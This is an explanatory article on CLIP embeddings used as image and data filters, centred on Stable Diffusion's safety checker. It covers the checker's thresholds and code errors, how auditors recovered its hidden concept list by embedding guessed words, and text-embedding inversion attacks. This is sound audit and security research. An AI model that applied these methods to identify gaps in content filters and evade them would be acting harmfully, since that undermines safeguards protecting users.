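# CLIP embeddings as safety filters and data filters, and what audits of them found

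## How CLIP vectors can be used as a filter

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021, is a pair of neural networks called encoders. One encoder turns an image into a vector of a few hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained the two together so that an image and a sentence describing it get similar vectors. A program can then measure how well any image fits any text by comparing their vectors.

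OpenAI published CLIP for research on image recognition, but other developers soon built filters with it. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts, came with a filter that uses CLIP embeddings to black out explicit images. LAION, a non-profit that publishes training data, used CLIP to choose which captioned images from the web to include in its datasets, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained on those datasets. Each filter compares a score computed from CLIP embeddings with a cut-off, called the threshold.

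### Training two encoders at once

*CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), a paper on grading image captions with CLIP, reports that OpenAI trained the model on 400 million image-caption pairs, collected by running about 500,000 search queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each. OpenAI released several versions of CLIP, two of which matter for filters. ViT-B/32 cuts an image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and produces vectors of 512 numbers, while the larger ViT-L/14 produces vectors of 768.

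Training runs in batches. A batch of N pairs holds N images and N captions, which makes N × N possible combinations, of which N are true and N² − N are false. For each image, the training program computes the similarity to every caption in the batch and turns those similarities into probabilities. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is low when the true caption gets nearly all the probability:

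loss for image i = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and τ is the temperature, which sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. The program computes the same loss from each caption to all the images and averages the two losses. Lowering this loss means raising the similarity of true pairs and lowering that of false ones. The temperature is learned during training, and *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives its final value in CLIP as 1/100.

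The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product (multiply the numbers position by position and add up) divided by the product of their lengths. Take an image with the made-up embedding (2, 1, 2) and a caption with (1, 2, 2). Their dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Both have length 3, because the squares of each vector's numbers add up to 9. The cosine is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A second caption at (−2, 2, 1) also has length 3, but its dot product with the image is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so its cosine is 0. Doubling every number in a vector doesn't change the cosine, which depends only on direction. CLIP's embeddings are usually scaled to length one, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product.

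### Why a good match scores only about 0.3

Real CLIP scores are far below 0.89. Using ViT-B/32, Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4. They multiply every score by 2.5 to stretch the range. *Modest-Align* (2025), a paper on training with loosely matched pairs, used the same encoder on four caption datasets and found that 91.9% to 99.1% of the pairs scored below 35, evidently the cosine times 100. As a rule of thumb, a caption that fits its picture scores between 0.2 and 0.35, though the lower bound is less firm than the upper because it depends on how loose a fit one accepts.

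One reason is that the loss depends on the differences between scores, not on how high they are. Suppose a batch has only two captions, and an image scores 0.30 with the true one and 0.25 with the false one. At a temperature of 1/100, that difference of 0.05 gives the true caption 99.3% of the probability. Scores of 0.90 and 0.85 would give the same 99.3%, because a constant added to every similarity cancels out of the fraction. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* that retrieval therefore succeeds whenever the true pair outscores every false one, whatever the absolute scores. But a filter with a fixed threshold depends on the absolute score, which training constrains only loosely.

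The other reason is that CLIP places images and captions in completely separate regions of its embedding space. Liang and colleagues found this separation, which they named the modality gap, when they embedded 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, a standard dataset. The centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius one.

The distance between the centres of the image and caption vectors explains much of the shortfall, but not all of it. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between two points is 2(1 − cosine). The average squared distance between an image and its own caption cannot be smaller than the squared distance between the two centres, which is 0.67. The average true pair therefore cannot score above 1 − 0.67/2, or about 0.66, however good the captions are. Something else must lower the scores from there to 0.3. *Modest-Align* attributes the low scores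 to weak pairs, but this is hard to accept as the main cause because, by its own figures, 91.9% of the pairs in MS-COCO also fell below the threshold, even though people wrote those captions specifically for the images. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) offers a more plausible explanation: images and captions carry unequal amounts of information, which limits how closely any training can align them. For example, a caption might mention only three of the hundreds of details in a photograph of a street.

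Researchers still disagree about where the gap comes from. Liang and colleagues give two causes. First, an untrained network's outputs all fall within a narrow cone, and two networks with different random starting weights have different cones, so the gap exists before training begins. Second, training preserves the gap. When they shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss went up, though this effect faded at higher temperatures. When they trained a model from scratch with the gap nearly closed at the start, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap to the use of contrastive loss in a high-dimensional space.

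Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) ran a cleaner test in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They gave two encoders the same architecture and identical starting weights, and trained both on altered images of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings still separated immediately. Mager and colleagues attribute this to the loss, because moving all of one encoder's embeddings away from all of the other's is an easy way to make false pairs less similar. Small networks trained on digits are very different from CLIP, but the experiment shows that the loss can produce a gap even when the encoders start out identical and both process images.

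The size of the gap between image and text vectors varies from model to model, which matters more for setting a threshold than where the gap comes from. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) compared OpenCLIP models, which are open reproductions of CLIP, and found that models about equally good at retrieval can have substantially different gaps. So a model's retrieval results don't show where to set its threshold.

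CLIP encoders can score on different scales, even when both come from OpenAI. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024), an audit of CLIP filtering, reports that keeping the best-scoring 30% of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, takes a cut-off of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with ViT-L/14. Neither encoder was clearly worse at selecting data. In *DataComp* (2023), the benchmark built on that collection, models trained on the two selections, each of 384 million pairs, averaged 0.527 and 0.529 over 38 test datasets. Because many pairs have similar CLIP scores, a small change in the threshold can remove a lot of data. With ViT-B/32, raising it by about 0.02, from the top-30% cut-off to 0.3, cut the selection by a third, from 384 million pairs to 258 million. Somebody who used 0.281 with ViT-L/14 would discard more than the intended 70%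 and get no error message. Setting the threshold separately for each encoder, either as a percentile or from a labelled sample, is safer.

### Three ways to build the filter

The first design compares each image with fixed concept vectors. A developer chooses words or phrases for what the filter should detect, runs them through the text encoder once, and stores the resulting vectors. For each new image, the program computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and every stored vector, and flags the image if any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept. Stable Diffusion's safety checker works this way. Nobody has to collect or label explicit images, but the chosen words alone define what the filter blocks. Each word or phrase also needs its own threshold, because some are more similar to images in general than others.

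Concept filtering is easy to confuse with zero-shot classification, the use that made CLIP well known. A zero-shot classifier compares an image with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", then picks the caption with the highest score. This only requires ranking the scores, which CLIP's training objective suits well. A concept filter instead has to decide whether a single score is high enough. High zero-shot accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that a filter made from the same encoder will work well.

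The second design compares each image with its own caption instead of a list of concepts, and keeps the pair if their cosine similarity, called the CLIP score, is above a threshold. LAION built LAION-400M and LAION-5B this way, using each image's alt-text (the description in the web page's code) as its caption. The score measures only how well the image and caption match, so this design is not a safety filter, even if it makes training data more useful. An explicit picture with an accurate explicit caption can pass, and a harmless family photo labelled "IMG_2041" will probably fail.

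The third design doesn't use the text encoder. People label a set of images as, for example, explicit or harmless, and a program computes their embeddings and trains a small classifier on them, leaving CLIP unchanged. In the simplest version, the classifier learns one weight per position in the vector and converts the weighted sum into a score between 0 and 1. LAION's classifier for sexual content, which outputs a score called p_unsafe, uses this design. The modality gap isn't a problem here because the classifier uses only image embeddings. However, the quality of the labels limits the quality of the filter, and the classifier is still tied to one encoder. For example, a classifier trained on ViT-L/14's 768-number vectors can't accept ViT-B/32's 512-number vectors.

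All three methods depend on the encoder capturing the relevant difference in the vector. If a medical photograph and an explicit one get almost the same embedding, no threshold or classifier applied to the embeddings can reliably separate them.

### Counting the mistakes

Call an image positive if the filter flags it. A false positive is a harmless image that the filter flags, and a false negative is a target image that it lets through. Two ratios summarise the errors:

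- Precision is the share of flagged images that really are targets.
- Recall is the share of all targets that the filter flags.

Raising the threshold of a concept filter usually increases precision and lowers recall. For filters that select training pairs, some people count the kept pairs as the positives, which changes what the two terms mean, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

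Precision also depends on how common the target is. Suppose a hypothetical filter that flags 90% of explicit images and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones is run on 10,000 images from each of three sources.

| Explicit images among 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The filter in every row has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of harmless images. Only the share of images that are harmless changes. On a test set that is half explicit, this filter would reach a precision of 95%, and a developer could publish that number in good faith. For users who mostly generate landscapes, the same filter would be wrong nearly every time it flagged an image. A precision figure tells readers little without the base rate, which is the share of targets in the test set.

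### What OpenAI wrote about deployment

OpenAI did not offer CLIP for this kind of work. In the *Model Card*, which describes the model's intended uses, OpenAI lists "any deployed use case of the model", commercial or not, as "currently out of scope". The quotation comes from OpenAI's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. The card there is labelled a modified copy of the original, but Hong and colleagues quote the same sentence.

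OpenAI justifies its limits on CLIP's use by citing a safety assessment that found a "high need for task specific testing", because CLIP's performance varies with the categories it is asked to distinguish. OpenAI requires thorough testing with a specific, fixed list of classes even for undeployed uses such as image search in a constrained setting. It also limits use to English, the only language in which it deliberately trained or evaluated the model.

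A checker that blocks pictures in a product is clearly a deployed use of CLIP. Using CLIP to choose training data is a less obvious case, because the filtering ends before anyone uses the resulting model, and none of the model card's examples covers it. Hong and colleagues argue that using CLIP as a filter to build a deployed model is deployment by definition. That seems right for a dataset assembled to train a commercial image generator, but more debatable for one assembled and used only for research.

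OpenAI also states in the model card that it crawled only websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images. If those policies worked, CLIP learned from comparatively few examples of the material that developers later used it to detect in explicit-image filters.

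## Blocking generated images with fixed concept vectors

Stable Diffusion's safety checker examines each finished image before the user sees it. It compares the image's CLIP embedding with 17 stored concept vectors, all for sexual content, and returns a black picture if the image is too similar to any of them. The checker is part of diffusers, Hugging Face's open-source library for running image generators. Its code came without documentation, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the procedure by reading the code for *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

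### How the checker reaches a decision

The checker takes five steps:

1. A preprocessor adjusts the pixel values so that their mean and variance resemble those of CLIP's training images.
2. The image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 turns the picture into 1,024 numbers, and a final matrix multiplication reduces them to an embedding of 768.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and three special-care vectors, which stand for depictions of children. If any similarity is above that vector's own threshold, the next step becomes stricter.
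4. The program computes the cosine similarity between the embedding and each of the 17 concept vectors, which also have their own thresholds.
5. If the image passes even one of those 17 thresholds, the program sets every pixel to black. It also logs a warning that suggests trying another prompt or seed, the number that fixes the random starting point of an image.

For each concept, the program calculates a margin:

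margin = cosine similarity − threshold + adjustment

The adjustment is normally 0 and becomes 0.01 after a special-care match. The program rounds the margin to three decimal places and blocks the image if the result is above zero for any concept. (The function that computes the similarities has the name cosine_distance in the code, which is misleading, because a higher value means a closer match.)

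Take an image that scores 0.185 on a concept whose threshold is 0.19. Its margin is 0.185 − 0.19 = −0.005, so it passes. If the same image also matches a special-care vector, the margin becomes 0.185 − 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.005, and the checker blocks it. Here are the results for that threshold at three levels of similarity:

| Similarity to the concept | Margin without a special-care match | Margin with a special-care match |
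|---|---|---|
| 0.195 | 0.005 (blocked) | 0.015 (blocked) |
| 0.185 | −0.005 (passes) | 0.005 (blocked) |
| 0.175 | −0.015 (passes) | −0.005 (passes) |

The adjustment changes the outcome only for images that fall less than about 0.01 short of a threshold. Rando and colleagues do not report how many images that is. A special-care match never blocks an image by itself, so an ordinary picture of a child passes unless it also comes close to one of the 17 sexual concepts.

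Rounding lets through some images that barely exceed the threshold. A similarity of 0.1904 against a threshold of 0.19 gives a margin of 0.0004, which rounds to zero, so the image passes. Hugging Face also wrote a version of the function for ONNX, a format for moving models between software frameworks. This version doesn't round, so it would block the same image. Few images will have margins this small, but a developer who compares the two versions on a large test set may find a few disagreements.

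### Conflicting descriptions of the 0.01 adjustment

Rando and colleagues describe the special-care rule in two incompatible ways. In their main text, a match lowers the 17 thresholds, which makes filtering more aggressive. In the pseudocode in their appendix, the adjustment is 0 if there is a match and 0.01 if there isn't. Implemented literally, the pseudocode would produce a checker that is stricter with ordinary images than with images that resemble depictions of children.

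The source code matches the main text, so the error is evidently in the pseudocode. In Hugging Face's version, the adjustment starts at 0 and changes to 0.01 only when an image passes a special-care threshold. The ONNX version gets the same result by multiplying a yes-or-no value for the special-care match by 0.01 and adding the product to every concept's margin. Boykis's *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* reprints the relevant lines as they stood in 2022, and they contain the same rule.

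According to a comment in the code, developers can make the filter stricter by raising the adjustment's starting value, though this also blocks more harmless images. But after a special-care match, the program replaces that value with 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to it, so a match makes the filter less strict if the starting value is above 0.01. Suppose a developer raises the starting value to 0.03, and an image scores 0.17 on a concept with a threshold of 0.19. Without a special-care match, the margin is 0.17 − 0.19 + 0.03 = 0.01, and the checker blocks the image, but with a match, the margin is 0.17 − 0.19 + 0.01 = −0.01, and the image passes.

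So any starting value above 0.01 reverses the purpose of the special-care vectors. In the ONNX version, raising the starting value affects an image only if it causes a special-care match, because that version leaves the value out of the 17 concept margins. To make the checker stricter for every concept, a developer can lower the 17 stored thresholds, which works in both versions and keeps the extra 0.01.

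### Reasons for the design

An image generator can produce an explicit picture from a harmless prompt, and a list of words forbidden in prompts has to cover every language and spelling. A program that examines the finished picture doesn't need to interpret the prompt. It also doesn't depend on the generator, so developers can use the same program with other models.

The checker can reject an image only after the computer has generated it, and the user then gets a black picture with little explanation. Rando and colleagues suggest adding a prompt filter alongside the checker, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL·E. They also think that removing sexual images from the training data would probably work much better than any output filter, though they didn't test this.

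The main advantage of text vectors is that they require no labelled images. This matters most for sexual images of children, which a developer can't lawfully collect as training examples. The checker instead checks separately for a child and for sexual content, and becomes stricter when it finds signs of a child. Rando and colleagues call this two-level approach sensible but its execution "quite simplistic". That seems fair, because when the picture probably contains a child, the checker only applies a fixed shift of 0.01, however strong the match.

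Text vectors also make the filter easy to extend. To add an eighteenth concept, a developer runs a new phrase through the text encoder and chooses a threshold for it. Choosing the threshold is hard because the modality gap leaves only a narrow range of usable scores. A similarity of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, which is close to perpendicular, while a well-fitting caption at 0.3 is still at about 73 degrees, so a difference of a few degrees determines whether an image is blocked.

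Rando and colleagues list the separate thresholds to two decimal places, and they differ only slightly. Nine of the 17 concepts have a threshold of 0.19, five have 0.21, and one each has 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. The three special-care vectors have 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22. A single threshold of 0.19 would flag more images, including harmless ones, for the seven concepts with higher thresholds. A single threshold of 0.22 would let more images through for 16 concepts.

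All 20 values are below 0.243, the cut-off for keeping the top 30% of CommonPool with the same encoder. A lower threshold is plausible because a concept of one or two words usually describes less of an image than a full caption. But it is unclear how the developers chose these values. Boykis describes the tuning as manual and based on human judgement, but she infers this from the code, not from any record of the developers' tests.

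A single match is enough to block an image, so the combined error rate can be high even if each concept's threshold keeps its own error rate low. Suppose each of the 17 concepts wrongly matched 0.5% of harmless images. If no harmless image matched more than one concept, the checker would block 17 × 0.5% = 8.5% of them. The real concepts are closely related, so some harmless images must match several, and the total would be lower. A developer who tunes the thresholds one at a time therefore also has to measure the error rate of all 17 together.

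The reasons for storing vectors instead of words are weaker. The developers told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Storing vectors also means the checker needs only CLIP's image encoder while it runs, because the text encoder has already computed them. The saving is modest, since Stable Diffusion loads a CLIP text encoder anyway to process prompts. The 20 vectors take up almost no space, at 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers.

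Hiding the words makes the checker harder to maintain, because a developer whose harmless image comes back black can't tell from the stored numbers what it resembled. The standard function also computes a margin for every concept and records which ones matched, but it discards those details and returns only the images and a yes or no for each. A developer who builds a similar filter would benefit from logging the margins, because they show which threshold caused a wrong block and by how much the image exceeded it.

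### A late addition to the release

Stability AI announced a research version of Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022 and released the model to the public 12 days later. According to Rando and colleagues, the research version had no safety checker until three days before the public release.

The code's history shows that the work was hurried. Patrick von Platen (2022), a developer of diffusers, was still rewriting Stable Diffusion's image-generation script on 19 August. The draft he replaced ran the checker only after saving the images and did nothing with the result, so it couldn't have blocked anything. His patch made the script run the checker first and save the checked images.

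Patrick Esser, one of the researchers who created Stable Diffusion, merged this work into the project. The merged script mistakenly swapped height and width when it converted the checked images back for saving, which would have flipped every picture across its diagonal. Such a visible error suggests that nobody had tested the script much before the merge.

The script generates an image, checks it and then writes it to disk on the user's own computer, without contacting a server. Anyone who can edit the script can remove this default check. It protects people who don't want to see explicit images, but it can't stop somebody who is determined to make them. If a company offers Stable Diffusion through a website, its customers can't remove the check because they can't change the code on its servers. Even there, Rando and colleagues considered the checker probably unsuitable for applications that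 need high safety standards.

Boykis, however, writes that the model people download and run themselves has no safety filter, and that the filter comes with the diffusers version. She is right that the model's weights contain no filter, but Esser's merge also added one to the official script for local use. Whether a user had the filter in 2022 therefore depended on the software used to run the model.

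In September 2022, Rando and colleagues found no model card for the checker and no description of the special-care rule. They had to search through proposed code changes that the maintainers hadn't accepted to learn which CLIP encoder it used. Anyone who wants to test or modify the filter needs to know this, because the stored vectors are only meaningful for the encoder that produced them. When the researchers shared their findings, the teams behind the checker acknowledged that it was far from perfect.

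### The checker in 2025 and 2026

Diffusers still appears to support the checker, based on its documentation and release notes. In July 2025, Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* listed the checker as a component of the main Stable Diffusion pipeline, which bundles a model with everything it needs to generate images. The setting `requires_safety_checker` was on by default. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed the same default for Safe Stable Diffusion, a variant with its own safety checker class.

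The latest evidence is indirect. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists no removal of the checker in versions 0.42.0 or 0.42.1, both from October 2026. Version 0.42.0 also fixed tests for Stable Diffusion, so the maintainers hadn't abandoned those pipelines. The ONNX version of the checker probably won't last as long, because version 0.41.0, also from October, deprecated ONNX support and directed users to a separate library called Optimum.

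Stable Diffusion 1 loads the checker by default, but versions 2 and 2.1 don't include it in the configuration that tells diffusers which components to load. A thread on Hugging Face's forum, *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, explains that users can add it themselves. One participant doubted that the checker was tied to any particular version of Stable Diffusion, and the code supports this, since the checker needs only a finished picture.

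SDXL, a larger successor, has a separate pipeline that also leaves the checker out. In another forum thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, a respondent confirms the omission and shows how to apply the old checker manually. So a developer who moves a product from Stable Diffusion 1 to one of these later models can lose the filter without deciding to remove it.

With each batch of images, the pipeline returns a field called nsfw_content_detected (NSFW stands for "not safe for work"). If the checker has run, the field holds a true or false value for each image. If no checker is present, the field is None, as in an example in the forum thread on version 2.1. Python treats None as false in a simple if-statement, so an application that checks only whether the field is true will handle unchecked images as if they had passed. The application should test for None separately and refuse to show the images,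 or at least raise an alarm.

The stored vectors and thresholds have changed less than the software around them. CompVis, the university research group that helped create Stable Diffusion, hosts them on Hugging Face in the *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* repository. The repository's history contains three changes: one created it, one added the weights in 2022, and one added a model card.

That card, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, was still mostly unfilled in June 2026. It lists CLIP ViT-L/14 as the parent model and detecting NSFW images as the intended use. The phrase "More information needed" appears more than 20 times, including under training data, testing data, metrics and results. The bias section consists of a general warning about language models and passages from OpenAI's card for CLIP, and includes no test of the checker itself.

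CompVis says the checker is for use with diffusers and not with transformers, Hugging Face's library for language and vision models, but the sample code at the end of the model card imports it from transformers. The card doesn't include the thresholds or the words used to make the 17 concept vectors.

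## Finding out which concepts the safety checker looks for

Stable Diffusion's developers released the safety checker's 17 concept vectors and three special-care vectors as numbers, without the words they were computed from. Someone asked for the words on GitHub, where Hugging Face develops diffusers, but the developers didn't point to any list. Rando and colleagues recovered nearly all of the words by guessing candidates, embedding them and comparing the results with the released vectors.

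### Testing words against the stored vectors

CLIP's text encoder always gives the same phrase the same vector. If an auditor embeds the phrase that a developer used, the result matches the vector stored in the safety checker, with a cosine similarity of 1 apart from rounding. A different phrase will almost certainly score lower, because to score 1 it would have to produce the same 768 numbers by chance. So an auditor can confirm a correct guess without the developers' help.

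These similarities are much higher than the 0.2 to 0.35 normal for a picture and a matching caption. Both vectors come from the text encoder, so the modality gap doesn't lower the score.

Rando and colleagues combined five public lists: the 10,000 most common English words, two collections of obscene or offensive words, a list of body parts, and the names of all Reddit forums with over 50,000 users. They encoded every entry with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, the version that the checker uses, and compared the resulting embeddings with the stored vectors. A similarity score of 1 meant that the entry was one of the checker's concepts.

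For each vector without an exact match, the researchers took the ten most similar single words and used them to guess phrases by hand. They found the concept "explicit content" this way, after the words "explicit" and "content" both scored high against the same vector.

Embedding the words and computing the similarities took about a minute on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. According to Rando and colleagues, most cloud providers rent out this card for less than a dollar.

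### Why a word list was enough

Rando and colleagues compare the stored vectors to password hashes. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that nobody can feasibly convert back. Websites store hashes so that a thief who copies the database doesn't get the passwords. But the thief can still hash a long list of likely passwords and look for matches. This is called a dictionary attack, and it succeeds whenever somebody has chosen a common word.

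A filter against explicit images has the same weakness, because only a small number of words could plausibly be on its list. Rando and colleagues point out that even a real hash function would therefore not have protected the list.

CLIP vectors are easier to attack than hashes because CLIP gives phrases with similar meanings similar vectors, so an auditor can tell which wrong guesses are close. The hash of "bicycle" has nothing in common with the hash of "bicycles", so trying one tells an auditor nothing about the other.

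The clues save the most time when an auditor tests phrases. A list of 10,000 words makes 100 million ordered pairs. At 10,000 phrases a minute, an auditor would need about a week to test every pair and about 190 years to test every three-word phrase. An auditor who combines only the ten best single words has at most 100 pairs to test, which takes less than a second.

### What was on the list

Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts and two of the three special-care concepts exactly. For the other three vectors, their best guesses had similarities of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.94.

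All 17 concepts are sexual. Sorted by kind, with the corrections that came later, they are:

| Kind of concept | Number |
|---|---|
| Sex or pornography in general | 4 |
| Nudity, including one concept for a child | 3 |
| Body parts | 6 |
| Age ratings, warnings and similar labels | 4 |

The three special-care concepts describe children. Two refer to girls and one to a child of either sex.

None of the concepts concerns violence or gore, which explains why Rando and colleagues could generate violent pictures without the checker blocking them. A company making an app for children might have read "NSFW" in the documentation and expected the checker to block a picture of a bloody injury. The special-care concepts wouldn't help, since they only make the 17 sexual checks stricter.

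Labels such as "18+" and "NSFW" are an odd choice for an image filter because they describe how somebody has classified a picture, rather than naming something visible in it, as a word for a body part does. CLIP can only have learned them from the images that people attached them to on the web. A developer therefore can't predict what these four concepts block by reading the words, because it depends on how other people used them.

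### A public list confirms the search and corrects three guesses

After Rando and colleagues released their paper, somebody told them that the words were already public, in a plain list in a settings file in one of LAION's GitHub repositories. The developers hadn't mentioned the list when asked about the concepts, and nothing in the repository explained how Stable Diffusion used them. The repository's front page, Schuhmann's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022), describes only LAION's separate classifier for sexual content.

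The LAION list confirmed the exact matches and supplied the three missing phrases:

| Type of vector | Best guess | Similarity | Phrase on LAION's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Nudity, with no age given | 0.93 | Nudity of a child |
| Concept | A body part | 0.95 | The same body part, described as visible |
| Special-care concept | "small girl" | 0.94 | "little girl" |

The special-care guess was only a synonym for the actual concept. The first-row guess was a far more serious mistake, because an auditor who accepted it would have reported that none of the 17 main concepts referred to children, when one did. The two similarities differ by only 0.01, so an auditor can't tell from the score whether the missing detail is important.

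With the correct encoder, the right phrase has a similarity of 1, so a similarity of 0.93 shows that the guess is wrong, not that it has a 93% chance of being right. The second row is further evidence of this, because Rando and colleagues had already matched the same body part exactly to another stored vector, and one word can't produce two different vectors. They marked all three phrases as best guesses, and anyone who repeats this kind of audit should do the same with every match below 1.

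LAION's file lists five special-care concepts, but Stable Diffusion uses three. The developers may have dropped two before release, or LAION may have added two afterwards. Rando and colleagues couldn't explain the difference and blamed the loose organisation of a very new field.

The words are now used openly. A user, m1guelpf, published *nsfw-filter*, a standalone version of the checker, on Replicate, a site where developers host models for others to run. It has been run 8.4 million times. Its sample output names the matched special-care concepts in plain English, including "little girl", the wording on LAION's list. Rando and colleagues also published a notebook that shows which concepts an image matches.

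### Should the list have been secret?

The developers said they hid the words to spare users explicit language. Rando and colleagues accept this as a valid aim but think the disadvantages of hiding the words outweigh it. The concern is reasonable, since people of all ages used Stable Diffusion and many of them would have looked at its documentation. But the developers could have addressed it by describing the kinds of words on the list and putting the words themselves in a separate file with a warning.

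They also wanted to make reverse-engineering less likely. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, the contributor natolambert added a passage to Stable Diffusion's model card stating that the concepts were "intentionally hidden" for this purpose, and von Platen merged it. The same passage calls the thresholds "hand-engineered", which supports Boykis's guess that somebody tuned them manually.

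This second reason is much weaker. The search took a minute, and the list was on GitHub anyway. People who run Stable Diffusion on their own computers can remove the checker, or test as many images against it as they like, so they have little need for the list. Rando and colleagues found a reliable way past the filter that didn't require knowing the concepts.

Secrecy makes more sense for a company that runs a filter on its own servers, where users can't inspect or remove the code and the company can limit how often they try to get past it. Publishing the list of blocked concepts might then help somebody find gaps. Rando and colleagues still object to secrecy in such cases, and criticise OpenAI for describing DALL·E's filter in a blog post without naming the blocked concepts. They cite the computer security principle that a system's safety shouldn't depend on keeping its components secret.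 The comparison is imperfect, because a company can publish an encryption system's whole design and still keep the key secret, while a filter has no equivalent of a key. Even so, a company can tell its customers that a filter doesn't check for violence without publishing every word the filter uses.

The secrecy mainly hurt developers who built products with the checker. They couldn't tell what it covered, so they couldn't judge which additional filters they needed. In the discussion of natolambert's change, a reader asked for at least broad hints about what the checker detected besides nudity. It detected only sexual content, and saying so would not have exposed anyone to explicit words.

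Users also couldn't tell why an image had been wrongly blocked. Boykis got a black picture when she tried to generate an image of dolphins for a blog post. After reading the paper, she could infer that the image had come close to one of 17 sexual terms, but not which one, because the checker doesn't report it.

Rando and colleagues also worried that a developer could use a hidden list for censorship. Outsiders could not detect this without an audit. Stable Diffusion's list contained only sexual concepts, but the blocklist in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, included political terms. According to NYU's *Banned*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt found that Copilot contained a list of 1,170 blocked words, stored as hashes. Besides offensive terms, it included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there more to avoid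 embarrassment than to protect users.

### Recovering longer texts from embeddings

The checker's concepts are only one or two words long, which makes them easy to recover. Longer texts are harder, especially with CLIP.

In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model to reconstruct captions from their vectors, a method that needs no word list. Given vectors from CLIP ViT-L/14, the safety checker's encoder, the model reproduced 28.5% of the test captions exactly. It recovered 81.8% of captions like "an orange cat", but only 37.2% of those like "a cat chasing a dog" and 14.0% of those like "an orange cat to the left of a dog".

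It got only 33.0% of captions that named a single object without describing it, partly because it tended to invent details. A dictionary search works best on these short texts, so the two methods complement each other.

CLIP probably discards so much because its training rarely requires it to distinguish a cat chasing a dog from a dog chasing a cat. The size of its vectors doesn't explain the losses. SBERT, a text-only encoder, also produces 768 numbers, and 41.6% of the captions could be recovered from them. Kamath and colleagues also trained an encoder specifically to make its vectors decodable, and 92.9% of the captions could be recovered from its 1,024 numbers.

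*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) used a different method on the same encoder. It started with random word fragments and adjusted them until their vector was close to that of an unknown caption. Across 100 captions, the reconstructions reached a similarity of 0.89 but contained only 34.4% of the original words, usually in the wrong order. This is further evidence that two texts can have very similar CLIP vectors even when their wording differs greatly.

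Embeddings from encoders made for document search reveal much more. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, which uses near misses in much the same way as Rando and colleagues did, but automatically. One model generates a guess at the text, and the program embeds it. A second model then revises the guess based on the difference between its embedding and the original, and the program repeats these corrections. At best, Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly (tokens are words or parts of words).

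*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main Vec2Text results with small discrepancies. Vec2Text even recovered some password-like strings, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture, but its performance depended heavily on the length of the text.

Newer commercial encoders are still vulnerable, though recovery rates were lower in the latest test. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. It recovered 47.4% of health instructions and 24.5% of general instructions exactly, ignoring capitalization. For Mistral's encoder, the figures were 31.6% and 18.5%.

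An attacker might recover more than these percentages suggest, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and trained each model only once. However, the health instructions may have been easier to recover because many had similar wording, so the result might not apply to a doctor's notes. Training the model for OpenAI's encoder took about two and a half days on five graphics cards, compared with the minute that Rando and colleagues needed for their word list.

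Other researchers have reduced the preparation that embedding inversion attacks require. *ALGEN* (2025) describes an attack that needs only a few leaked vectors, whereas earlier ones needed 100,000 or more examples. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method that works on different encoders without retraining. On a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, this method recovered sensitive information in over 80% of cases for every encoder tested.

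Other short lists of concepts can be recovered from their embeddings much as the safety checker's was, but long texts can be recovered less reliably. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares the published methods of reconstructing text and finds that all of them require either access to the encoder or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. Anyone could download CLIP, so the checker's list was not protected by limited access to the encoder. A developer who needs to hide a list has to keep the vectors on a server or use an encoder that outsiders can't query.

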